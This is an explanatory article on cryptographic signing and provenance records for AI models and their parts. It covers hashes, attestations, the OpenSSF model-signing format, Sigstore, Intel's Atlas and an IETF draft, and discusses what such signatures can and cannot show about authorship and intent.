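# Cryptographic provenance for AI model components: linking parts of a model to human authors and stated intent

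## What a signature on part of a model can say

Cryptographic provenance for AI models attaches signed records to a trained model, or to parts of one, so that people who download it can check where it came from. The tools come from ordinary software, whose publishers have signed their programs for decades. Here they are applied to neural networks, which consist mostly of weights, the numbers a network learns in training that together determine what it does. The network applies its weights in stages, called layers, and each layer holds one or more tables of weights, called matrices. A model component is any separable part of a model, such as a layer, a single matrix, a configuration file, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) or an adapter (a small set of added weights that someone trains to change the behaviour of an existing model).

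Components matter because several parties often work on one model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that the team that trains a large general-purpose model is generally not the team that deploys it. Others may adapt or compress the model in between. Whoever runs the result may want to know who is responsible for each part and what that person meant it to do. Cryptography is good at establishing who is responsible but fairly bad at establishing what they intended.

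### Signing a small matrix

Suppose a publisher wants strangers to be able to check that they have received this matrix unchanged:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.31 | 0.08 |

The publisher starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. In a toy example, the publisher writes the weights in hundredths, row by row, as 12, 40, 31 and 8. Multiplying them by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adding the results gives 12 + 80 + 93 + 32 = 217. The hash is the remainder when 217 is divided by 33, which is 19.

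The publisher then signs the hash using a pair of keys, a private key that only the publisher holds and a public key that everyone can have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the standard for US federal agencies, approves RSA, among other methods. In a toy version of RSA, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and all arithmetic is again on remainders after division by 33. The publisher raises the hash, 19, to the seventh power, which leaves a remainder of 13, so the signature is 13. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives 2,197 and leaves a remainder of 19. That equals the hash that the checker calculates from the matrix, so verification succeeds.

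If someone changes 0.31 to 0.32, the sum becomes 220 and the hash becomes 22. The signature is still 13, and its cube still leaves a remainder of 19, not 22, so verification fails. The checker learns that this is not the matrix the publisher signed, but not who changed it or why.

The toy scheme provides no security. A forger could raise the first weight by 0.02 and lower the second by 0.01, and the hash would still be 19. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can also work out the private key. Real hash functions prevent the first attack. NIST calls a hash function secure when it is computationally infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash, or a message that fits a given hash. Real RSA keys prevent the second attack by using numbers hundreds of digits long. The scheme still depends on the owner keeping the private key secret.

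A real hash, like the one in the toy example, depends on the order in which the weights are stored. If we store the same matrix column by column instead of row by row, the order becomes 12, 31, 40, 8, the sum becomes 226 and the hash becomes 28. Verification then fails, although every weight is the same and a program that knows the new order would get identical behaviour from the model. Because a hash identifies bytes rather than a function, a failed check may mean sabotage or that somebody converted the file to another format.

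### From a key to a name

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Because a public key is only a number, anyone checking the first of these needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to a particular laboratory or person.

A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation called a certificate authority, that ties a public key to a name. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a short paper from an open-source project that builds public logs, describes the certificates that web browsers rely on. The authority claims that it has permission to certify a certain key for a certain website. The browser acts on this claim without being able to test it, and only the website's owner can tell whether the authority really had permission. If an authority issues bad certificates, the browser's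 maker can remove it from the list of authorities that the browser accepts. Trusting the name on a signature therefore depends on trusting the organisation that certified it, and on someone being willing to punish that organisation for false claims.

Keys also get stolen. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* gives the example of a phone that installs any update with a valid signature from the manufacturer. A thief with the manufacturer's key could sign a malicious update for one targeted user, and the manufacturer might never find out. The remedy is a transparency log, a public, append-only record of signatures where people can detect deletions or changes. If phones accept only updates that appear in the log, the thief has to add the malicious update's signature to it, and the manufacturer can watch the log for signatures it never made.

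*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an internet standard for signed statements about any product. The log's operator checks each statement against a registration policy, adds it to the record and returns a receipt, which anyone can later verify without contacting the log. The operator does not judge whether the statement is true, and may not be able to read it, since the standard allows encrypted statements. A signer can therefore log a false statement but cannot later deny or remove it, which is why Birkholz and colleagues present transparency as a way to hold dishonest signers accountable, not as a way to keep them out.

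A bare signature on a matrix means whatever the signer and checker agreed beforehand that it means. It might mean "we made this" or "this is fit for some purpose", and the signature itself doesn't show which. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing how software gets built, describes the usual solution. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact with the meaning written into it, so the signature only has to show who made the statement. The subject field identifies the artifact by its hash, and the predicate field holds whatever the signer wants to assert.

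Hardware engineers use "attestation" in a narrower sense, for a measurement that a chip signs. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes a trusted execution environment as hardware that protects a running program and its data from everyone else with access to the machine, and that can often sign evidence of which program is running. This attestation makes the hardware useful for provenance. NIST's glossary entry *ZKP* defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

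### Three kinds of signed claim

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) applies these tools to machine-learning models. The coalition is an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, and the paper's editors came from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters. The coalition's governing board approved the paper in September 2025, and OASIS Open announced it that November in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

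The paper sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim asserts something else about the model, such as its score on a particular test. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A".

Under the coalition's rule, the consumer of a model first decides whether to trust identity A, and only then checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the consumer can take the content of the claim as A's word. If the claim later proves false, the consumer trusts A less next time. No central body certifies that claims are true. The Trillian project, whose model the coalition adopted, adds that, depending on the stakes, the consumer can either act on the claim now and rely on others to catch lies, or wait until somebody has verified it.

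Who could catch a lie depends heavily on the kind of claim. Anyone who holds the file can test an integrity claim in seconds. A property claim about a test score takes more effort to check, but anyone with the weights and the test can rerun it. A provenance claim is much harder to check. If A claims to have trained a model only on a certain dataset, the people who could contradict A are mostly A's employees, unless outside machinery such as trusted hardware monitored the training. Trillian also requires a verifier for every part of a compound claim. "We trained this adapter on licensed documents and it improves legal research" needs one person who can inspect the licences and another who can measure the improvement.

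The Coalition for Secure AI advises against signing each of a model's files separately, because the files might get out of sync and the consumer would have to check many signatures. It recommends that the producer put a single signature on a manifest, a list of all the model's files with their hashes. OpenSSF's signature format for models works this way. With one hash per file, a consumer who uses only some of the files can check only those. For very large files, the producer can hash portions. A "signature on part of a model" is therefore usually one line in a signed list, covering a file or a slice of a file. Files and layers don't generally coincide, so a producer who wants to make a claim about layer 12 has to extract that layer's numbers, fix an order and format for them, and hash the result.

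The coalition acknowledges that signing does not guarantee that a model performs well, is fair or withstands attack. Nor does a signature reveal earlier tampering. An insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, so the coalition wants a signature as early as possible and a further attestation at release. Elsewhere the paper claims too much, suggesting that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. Nothing in the mechanism supports this. A valid signature would help a producer show that a tampered file was not its own, but if the signed model itself did the damage, the signature would help the claimant tie that model to the producer.

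### Why a layer has no author

In all three kinds of claim, identity A is the author of the statement but may not be the author of the weights. It is not obvious that a layer's weights have a human author at all.

A source file in ordinary software has authors in a plain sense. Somebody typed each line (or pasted it), and version-control systems record who last changed it. Nobody types a weight. Training usually begins with random numbers, and a program adjusts them in a long series of small steps. At each step the program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error on each, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the total. For layer k the step is

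Wₖ ← Wₖ − η · Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂Wₖ

Here Wₖ is the layer's weight matrix, η is a small number that sets the step size, and ℓᵢ is the model's error on example i. The derivative ∂ℓᵢ/∂Wₖ measures how that error would respond to a small change in the layer's weights. The sum runs over every example in the batch, so each update to the matrix combines contributions from all of them.

The other layers enter through the derivative. If the layer multiplies its input by Wₖ, then

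∂ℓᵢ/∂Wₖ = δₖ,ᵢ · (hₖ₋₁,ᵢ)ᵀ

The term hₖ₋₁,ᵢ is the input to layer k on example i, and it depends on all the earlier layers. The term δₖ,ᵢ measures how sensitive the error is to the layer's output, and it depends on all the later layers.

A model with two weights can show the consequence. Its output is w₂ · w₁ · x. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the step size is 0.1, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Ann contributes one example (input 1, right answer 3) and Ben another (input 2, right answer 2). In the first step, Ann's example raises w₁ by 0.2 and Ben's lowers it by 0.8, so w₁ falls to 0.4. By the same calculation, w₂ falls to 1.7.

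The first step's change in w₁ can be divided between Ann (+0.2) and Ben (−0.8). In the second step, Ben's example pushes w₁ up by about 0.22. If his example had been the only one in the first step, it would now push w₁ up by about 0.44. Ann's example in the first step therefore halved Ben's contribution in the second, and no rule determines which of them the difference should be attributed to. An example's effect on w₁ depends just as much on the other layer. If w₂ had started at −2, the same example from Ann would have pushed w₁ down by 1.0 in the first step.

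A real training run repeats this over enormous numbers of examples and weights. Even with a log of every batch, one could not divide the finished matrix among the people whose data went in, because each batch's update depends on all the updates before it.

Lines of code depend on each other, as weights do. A line that one person wrote can do something harmful only because of a line that somebody else wrote elsewhere, so for behaviour the contrast between code and weights is one of degree. But each line of code still has a person who put it there, and an investigator can begin by asking that person why. For a weight of 0.4, there is no such person to ask. Training the model again without Ben's examples and comparing the results would measure Ben's influence on behaviour, but it would require another training run and would not identify a part of the matrix as Ben's.

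An exception to this argument is that a party that freezes the rest of the model and trains only a small added piece, such as an adapter, can at least claim that piece as a whole.

Anyone can hash the content of an ordinary layer, and anyone with a key can sign the hash, but the signer is roughly like the publisher of a book with no identifiable writer. The signer can still be an accountable author, meaning a person or organisation that others can identify and hold responsible for the component. That accountability depends on somebody deciding to vouch for the component, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics of training. The signer also doesn't have to be a person. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to be an organisation, a device or a user, and the issuer may be a reviewer who had no part in making the component.

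### Three things called intent

Someone who asks what a component is *for* may mean any of three things, and these can differ even if nobody is lying.

Suppose a company trains an adapter to answer customers' questions about their bills. The adapter's model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses and limits, gives the purpose as "support for billing enquiries". This text is the declared purpose, and the training program doesn't use it. The program minimises a training objective, the error ℓ in the formula above, which here might be the mismatch between the model's next word and the next word in 50,000 old support conversations. The engineer who built the adapter hopes that it will give correct answers and admit when it doesn't know. This is the hoped-for behaviour, and perhaps nobody wrote it down.

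Suppose the human agents in those old conversations often guessed confidently. The training objective then rewards the adapter for doing the same. The declared purpose is still accurate, because the adapter does answer billing enquiries, and the training did what the formula specifies, but the engineer did not get the result they hoped for. The adapter's learned behaviour is separate from its declared purpose, its training objective and the engineer's hope, and the company can discover it only by testing the adapter or waiting for complaints.

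The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a producer could add a model card to the signed statement as an extra field, which would bind the declared purpose to particular weights and a particular signer. A provenance claim can cover the training objective, because the objective is part of the training run's code and settings, which also have hashes. The hoped-for behaviour can be hashed only after somebody writes it down, which makes it another declaration.

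A signed statement of intent may also fail one of the requirements in Trillian, that every claim be falsifiable. An outsider would find it close to impossible to refute "We meant this adapter to be honest", but could easily refute "This adapter admitted ignorance on 90 of these 100 unanswerable questions", given the questions and the weights. An author who wants a signed intention to be taken seriously would do better to sign the second kind of statement, or both together, so that a stranger can compare the aim with the result. Even then, the signature shows only that the author made the claim. The test has to establish whether training put the intended behaviour into the weights, and it covers only the questions it includes.

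Four questions therefore help in assessing any record that is supposed to connect part of a model to a person and a purpose. Which bytes does it cover (the whole model, one file, or one matrix), and in which format? Whose key signed it, and who vouches that the key belongs to the named signer? Which process does it describe, and did anyone other than the signer observe that process? Is the purpose it records a declaration, a training objective, or a hoped-for behavior that somebody turned into a test?

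## Signing a whole model: the OpenSSF standard and NVIDIA's catalogue

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing all the files of a model with a single signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it on 25 June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of a group led by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The format is not specific to neural networks. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 that the software treats a model as a collection of files in a directory. The same library can therefore sign datasets or the instruction files of AI agents with almost no changes.

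### From a folder to a signature file

Signing takes four steps, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes as nested layers. The program first hashes every file in the model's folder with a standard function such as SHA-256, and writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. It can also split large files into shards and hash them separately, so that several processors can work at once. The default shard size is 1 GB, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the signing software.

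Next the program puts the manifest into a statement that follows in-toto, an open format for attestations with the subject and predicate fields already described. The *Statement layer specification* adds a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and allows several subjects, which in a model signature are the model's files. Third, the program wraps the statement and its signature in a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), so that both are stored in one file.

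In the last step, the program adds whatever is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source set of signing tools and services that ordinary software projects already use. The bundle is a detached signature, a small separate file stored alongside the model, so signing doesn't require altering the weights or inventing a new format for them.

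To verify the model, the checker's program tests the signature on the statement, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the statement. Red Hat tried this on a small IBM model, granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The untouched copy passed, but after Red Hat deleted one configuration file, the program reported a signature mismatch, even though the weights were unchanged. A model that combines new weights with the tokenizer from an older release also fails the check, even if both are genuine.

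A bug in the verification program or an option the user picks can let tampering go undetected. According to Sigstore's change log, the command-line tool in the first stable release could also print that verification had passed after it had failed, and exit with a success code. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have let a tampered model through. Version 1.0.1 fixed this bug. Version 1.1.0 then added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient, but it lets an attacker add a file without causing verification to fail.

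### Signing without keeping a key

OMS works with several kinds of key. Google recommends keyless signing as the default, arguing that the average developer doesn't want to look after private keys and replace stolen ones.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains keyless signing. The signer logs in with an ordinary Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login provider issues a token that confirms who logged in. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties a public key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the signer doesn't have to keep the private key. The software signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's public transparency log. The log entry is timestamped, so a checker can later confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

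A user verifying a signature must supply the account that should have signed and its login provider. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the current software, says that verification has no sensible default. Maruseac pointed out on the podcast that several publishers on the model hub Hugging Face offer "Llama" models. One is Meta, which makes Llama, and others are security researchers demonstrating that a name is not enough. Each could produce a valid signature from its own account, so the user would still need another source to learn which account is Meta's.

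A company that already has certificates can use those instead. A certificate authority vouches for the company's name, which probably means more to a stranger than an email address, but the company has to guard a long-lived private key. Signers can also use a bare key, but it has no name attached, so the checker must get the public key some other way and trust whoever supplies it. A self-signed certificate contains a name, but only the signer vouches for it. Version 1.1 also lets signers use a key stored in a hardware device. None of these methods puts a log entry in the bundle, so a company whose key has leaked has no public record to search for signatures it didn't make.

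Keyless signing replaces the risk of a stolen key with the risk of a stolen account. The log protects against misuse only if somebody reads it. In its documentation, Sigstore tells signers to watch the log for their own identity, but in October 2025 the project was still developing a tool for this. An account holder could sign two versions of a model, log both and send them to different customers, and both would verify. Anyone who compared the log entries could discover this, but Google overstates the protection when it says that logging rules out such "split-view attacks" and ensures that every user gets exactly the same model. If a company runs its own private copy of Sigstore, outsiders may not be able to read the log at all.

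### NVIDIA, Kaggle and the missing count

The signing software came before the specification. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's first stable version on 4 April 2025. Maruseac explained on the podcast that the tools were all in Python, while other developers prefer Go, C++ or Rust, so the group wrote a separate specification of the format that anyone could implement.

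The best-documented user is NVIDIA, which publishes models in a catalogue called NGC. Sources differ on when signing began there. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper says that every NVIDIA model published in the catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. Maruseac says April, and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* gives July 2025. March is before the first stable release and three months before the specification, so NVIDIA probably started with a trial format. Maruseac recalled that some early adopters were using a test version when 1.0 came out and broke compatibility. Version 1.0.1 restored the ability to check such signatures, reproducing their old bugs. Neither source names the adopters.

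HiddenLayer specifies that NVIDIA signs the models it publishes itself. Nobody disputes this, but all of these accounts come from organisations that built the format or work with it, and none reports an outside audit. A signature adds little for a customer who downloads directly from NVIDIA and trusts its website. It is more useful when the files come from elsewhere, such as a mirror site or a colleague's disk.

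Maruseac described a different set-up for Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and models. In this set-up, Kaggle's upload library calls the signing library to generate a signature as the user uploads a model, and Kaggle's servers then verify it. This takes almost no effort from the user, but the record starts at the upload, so if somebody has already altered the weights on the developer's machine, Kaggle's library signs the altered weights.

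Maruseac also wants hubs to show a "verified" badge, so that people who trust the hub needn't run the check themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that with signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated". That holds for users who verify the files on their own machines, but users who rely on the badge still have to trust the hub, which is the distributor, to report honestly.

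Neither OpenSSF nor the coalition says how many models on public hubs are signed, but most of the work of getting signing adopted seems still to be done. In July 2026 Maruseac listed hubs, machine-learning frameworks and tools such as Ollama, which downloads models in the background, as places where signing still needed adoption. He said frameworks like PyTorch might in future refuse to load a model with a bad signature. The software reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025, still labelled alpha, and Maruseac expected version 1.2 "soon".

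### Three levels and one growing file

The Coalition for Secure AI defines three maturity levels for model signing. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, a producer treats the model as an opaque file and binds its contents to an identity. Level 2, signature chaining and lineage, adds verifiable links between a model and the things it depends on, such as the model it came from. Level 3 adds structured attestations about how the producer trained the model, what properties it has and whether it complies with rules, in a form that a company's software can use to accept or reject models automatically. The coalition sets no test for reaching a level. According to the reports, NVIDIA and Kaggle put one signature over a list of hashes, which is level 1.

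An OMS signature file can currently hold only one predicate, so each further claim needs its own file. Maruseac gave the example of a model that is tested on a dataset and then compressed. After many such steps, a release might consist of a few weight files and tens of signature files. Version 2 of OMS would put all the attestations into one file. Maruseac hopes that GUAC, a separate OpenSSF tool, could then read these records and, if a dataset turns out to be bad, list every model in use that was trained on it.

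The group had not settled the design by July 2026. The first proposal was a text file with one signed statement per line, but anyone can delete a line. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the contributor ralphbean considered whether the main signature should cover that file's hash. This would expose deletions, but the signature would also become invalid whenever somebody added a legitimate statement, such as a security scan a year after release. ralphbean therefore argues for keeping the statements independent and letting each consumer require the ones it needs.

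This protects a consumer who knows what to expect. A company that requires a provenance record signed by the producer will notice if the record is missing, but it would not notice the removal of an unfavourable audit it had never heard of. ralphbean also opposes putting information in the model signature if another attestation could hold it better, though the plan in the software's documentation is still to store model cards there. The choice matters to a reader who wants a statement of purpose tied to the weights, because a separate statement can disappear without affecting the signature on the model.

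### What hashing costs

To hash a model, a computer has to read every byte of it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that a conventional processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8.6 GB in their tests. At that rate, 100 GB would take about five minutes and a terabyte about fifty. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, introduce the problem with similar figures of several minutes for 100 GB and tens of minutes for models approaching 1 TB. Such delays are tolerable for someone who downloads a model once, but a company that checks dozens of models a day would use hours of processor time, by Spoczynski and Melara's estimate.

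Both teams move the hashing to the GPU, the chip that usually runs the model. Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the result of the one before, which wastes a chip built to do thousands of operations at once. Gan and Ghodsi's program, Sentry, uses a Merkle tree instead. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block independently. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains.

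Gan and Ghodsi's headline result is a 269-fold speed-up, but this was for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. OMS signers are more likely to use SHA-256, which modern processors have built-in instructions for. With SHA-256, the speed-up on the same GPU ranged from 1.1-fold to 30-fold, depending on the model and the method. Gan and Ghodsi also compared Sentry with hashing in one long sequence. A conventional processor with many cores could hash the nine 1 GB shards of GPT2-XL in parallel, which would narrow the gap further. Spoczynski and Melara claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This is hard to believe because, by their own figures, reading a gigabyte from a GPU's memory takes about a millisecond, which would leave no time for the hashing.

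A Merkle-tree hash also differs from the plain hash of the same file, so the signer and checker have to agree on the method in advance, just as they have to agree on the order of the weights.

Hashing on the GPU is faster and also protects against tampering while the model is being loaded. If the CPU checks the model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine's memory can change the weights in between. Sentry checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory.

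### Checking one layer

OMS cannot verify a single layer alone unless that layer has its own file. According to Sigstore's documentation, the items in a manifest could in principle be files, shards or tensors (named tables of weights inside a model), but the software supports only files and shards. Red Hat notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of around 20 GB and refuses files above 50 GB. File boundaries therefore depend partly on what is easy to upload.

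Signing a separate hash for every layer takes little time or storage. Sentry can produce these hashes, and Gan and Ghodsi count every named tensor as a layer, which gives the image-recognition model ResNet152 932 layers. Including all of them increased the signed record from 558 bytes to 294 KB and the signing time from about 9 milliseconds to 38. Hashing each layer was slower than hashing the whole model at once, especially for models with many small layers, but still faster than hashing on a conventional processor.

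Gan and Ghodsi suggest using these records when someone retrains a few layers of a model and leaves the rest frozen. A third party could then confirm that layer 12, for example, is bit-for-bit identical to the one in the original release, and would know which layers to check for changes. But the record would name whoever signed the list, who may not be the person who retrained the layers.

### The account that signed and the people who trained

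If a user verifies a model and the certificate names an engineer's work account, the user learns that somebody who controlled that account signed those files. The engineer may only have logged in on release day. The certificate doesn't name the other people who chose the training data, wrote the training code, picked the objective and decided that the test results were good enough. A company certificate gives even less detail about people, but it is more useful to anyone who wants to complain because it identifies an organisation with an address.

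When signing is automated, the certificate does not name an individual. Sigstore can issue certificates to workloads, which are programs that run on services such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud, and it identifies them by the location of a script or the name of a service account. The company can presumably look up who edited the script and who started it, but an outsider has only the script's location.

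Spoczynski and Melara describe the same problem across companies. They list the parties that may have contributed to a deployed model, including data suppliers, the original model's creator, the firms that fine-tuned or compressed it, and its operator. When the model misbehaves, a single signature doesn't help an investigator decide whose contribution was at fault. They call for each party to sign its own part but have not built a system for it.

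A model can be sabotaged before anyone signs a release. Gan and Ghodsi cite a 2024 BBC report that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged the company's internal models. Maruseac described what seems to be the same kind of case on the podcast, without naming a company. In that account, an intern tampered with a checkpoint (a saved copy of a half-trained model) from a colleague's training run, the run restarted from the bad copy, and the finished model was less accurate.

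If the company had signed the finished model, the signature would have verified, because the hash would have covered the sabotaged weights. The certificate would have named the company or its release account, not the intern. Google's case for signing assumes that "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern, Maruseac and colleagues (2025) list two kinds of danger to open models: an attacker may replace a model with something malicious, or a developer may train the model on poisoned data or with a vulnerable framework. A release signature protects only against replacement, and only from the moment of signing.

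Signing every checkpoint would have given the company a better chance. The training program would sign each checkpoint under the training job's identity when saving it, and verify the signature before resuming. An altered file would fail the check. It would still fail if the intern signed it again from a personal account, because the program would accept only the job's identity, and the log would contain the intern's account name. Hashing speed matters most here because hashing would slow every save. GPT2-XL took 34 seconds to save in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, so another 26 seconds of hashing would lengthen each save by about three quarters. Sentry can hash and sign the checkpoint while it is still in the GPU's memory.

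But an intern may have permission to edit the training code or the data. Then the training run produces the damaged weights, the program signs them correctly, and every later check succeeds. Sentry's threat model excludes this by assuming that the machines that sign are secure. An investigator could at least tell from checkpoint signatures that nobody had altered the saved files, which suggests that the problem came from the code, the data or the machine. To find out which, the investigator would need a record of what went into each stage of training, and the intern must not be able to rewrite that record.

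## Recording how a model was trained: Intel's Atlas

Intel Labs designed Atlas to keep that kind of record. It covers a model's life from data preparation to deployment and is partly for companies that pay someone else to train a model. In OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025), the slides of an online talk, Marcela Melara of Intel lists what such a customer may want to know, including which dataset the contractor used, whether the contractor's copy of PyTorch was legitimate and what platform the job ran on.

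### One record per step

Atlas divides model development into steps, such as cleaning a dataset, training on it or fine-tuning the resulting model. A monitoring program runs alongside each step and hashes every input and output file. It also records the training settings and any changes to the data or weights, then signs all of this as one record, which Intel's researchers call a transformation attestation.

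Each record also contains the hashes of earlier records. If steps 1 and 2 produced the inputs to step 3, the third record is

A₃ = Sign(h(inputs), h(outputs), details of the run, h(A₁), h(A₂))

Here h is the hash function, and A₁ and A₂ are the records of the earlier steps. If someone edits A₁, its hash no longer matches the one stored in A₃, so they would also have to replace A₃ and every record that follows from it. Atlas also puts the records in a transparency log, which makes the replacement easier to detect.

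None of this would stop the person running the job from signing a false record. Atlas therefore runs the training inside a trusted execution environment and signs the record with a key that the hardware generates. The chip signs hashes of the firmware and software it has loaded, so anyone who trusts the chip's maker can tell which program ran, but not whether the program was good.

Atlas relies on "golden values", which are hashes of files and software that the log lists as correct. The verification software starts with the model's own record. It checks that the expected parties signed the record and that the model's hash matches the golden value, then compares the software and operations in the record with the hardware's evidence. Next it looks up the earlier records whose hashes appear in this one and keeps tracing back as far as the user's policy requires. A bank might trace a model to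 its raw data, while a hobbyist might stop at the base model.

When the intern in the earlier example edits the training code, its hash no longer matches the golden value, so verification fails. If the intern managed to get the edit approved, verification would succeed, but the investigator would still know exactly which version of the code ran, and the version-control system might show who changed it. Atlas itself wouldn't identify the intern, because the key that signs the record belongs to a machine.

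Intel's researchers also claim that the log lets a verifier detect undeclared dependencies and deliberate omissions. This can only be true of material that enters the pipeline as a separate file. If a developer mixes forbidden text into a dataset on a laptop before starting the pipeline, Atlas records the hash of the mixed file but not how it was made.

### The prototype and the released tool

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. It writes its records in the format that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed to document the source and history of media such as photographs. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the format to datasets, software and models. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.

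Intel's researchers tried the prototype on a pipeline that fine-tunes and deploys BERT, an older language model, and on a second model that ranks search results. Recording slowed training by less than 8% in all their tests, and most of the slowdown came from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and reusing earlier results for unchanged parts cut it by up to half.

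The measurements are preliminary, according to the researchers, and are weak evidence about the largest models. BERT's larger version has about 340 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the number in the biggest Llama 3.1 model. The prototype's trusted hardware, Intel TDX, protects programs on CPUs, whereas large models train on thousands of GPUs. Intel's researchers list GPU attestation and training across several machines as future work.

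Intel has since released an open-source command-line tool that implements parts of Atlas. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller explain in *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance* that the tool writes its record after a step such as fine-tuning has finished, and that the trusted hardware is optional. Without the hardware, anyone relying on the record has to trust that the person who ran the tool linked the right dataset to the model. By July 2026 the tool could also produce OMS signatures, but its documentation, *atlas-cli 0.3.0*, still warned against using it in production.

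### A curator, a trainer and an evaluator

Suppose a clinic wants a model that summarises hospital letters. Three organisations work on it and each signs one record. (The hashes here are shortened to four characters.)

| Signer | Files in the record | Earlier record it refers to | Signed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator | Dataset 7c41 | None | "These 40,000 letters come from patients who agreed to this use." |
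| Trainer | Dataset 7c41, base model b200 and code e19a go in; weights 5a03 come out | The curator's | "This code, run on these inputs, produced these weights." |
| Evaluator | Weights 5a03 and test set 90df | The trainer's | "The model made no serious error in 183 of 200 test summaries." |

The curator vouches for a description of the data and is not responsible for the model. The trainer vouches for having used the file 7c41, and the chip's evidence supports this if the trainer used Atlas with trusted hardware. The trainer does not vouch for the patients' consent and may never have read a letter. The evaluator vouches for a score on 200 summaries, but not for how the model was made. Nobody has vouched that the model is safe to use in a clinic, although someone who sees three valid signatures might well assume it is.

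Suppose that 6,000 of the patients never agreed. The clinic downloads the weights, and their hash, 5a03, matches the evaluator's record. That record leads to the trainer's, which leads to the curator's, and all the signatures and hashes are correct. The dataset contains the same bytes whether or not the patients agreed, so the training and the test score are the same too. Trusted hardware doesn't help, because the curator's claim was false before training began.

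The chain becomes useful once a patient complains, because the curator can't deny having made the claim and the clinic can look for every model that has 7c41 among its inputs. But an ordinary audit would have found the problem earlier. Consent is missing for 15% of the letters, so an auditor who contacted the patients behind 30 randomly chosen letters would have had a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.85³⁰) of finding at least one who hadn't agreed. The auditor could then sign a fourth record, which would add more than any further cryptography on the first three.

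### SLSA and a draft at the IETF

*Building Trust in ML* (Melara, 2025) describes Atlas as combining C2PA and SLSA with transparency logs and trusted hardware. SLSA originally covered software builds, which turn source code into a program that people can run. Google (2023) argued that training is also a build, so existing SLSA guidelines apply to it without special extensions. If someone found a security flaw in a machine-learning framework, a company with SLSA records could list the models it needed to retrain.

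Google also hoped that these records would help users spot a model that had trained for too short a time or on bad data. The first seems plausible, because a record can include the number of training steps. The second works only if the user already knows which data is bad, and the clinic would have had no reason to object to 7c41. Another weakness in the comparison with software is that a suspicious customer can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the two copies, but repeating a large training run could cost millions of dollars. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes its project on the subject as extending SLSA for AI development, so evidently not everyone shares Google's view that SLSA needs no extension.

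A proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would make the chain longer. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) specifies linked records for the training data, the weights, any compressed copy, the deployment and each answer the deployed model gives. For large models, the signer hashes every layer separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, so each layer has its own place in the record.

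Sharif's draft links data to weights less securely than Atlas does. Whoever signs the weights includes the hash of the training-data record, but the format has a field for hardware evidence at deployment and none for training, so a company could cite a clean dataset and train on a different one. Sharif lists false claims about data as a threat, yet the sample data record covers licensing with a field, "all_licensed: true", that a company could fill in falsely.

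The draft's Merkle tree is more useful for checking individual documents. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, a company could prove that one of them was in the dataset by revealing about 24 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte, without disclosing the other documents. The tree offers no equally short proof that a document was absent, which a company would need if someone wrongly accused it of using their letters.

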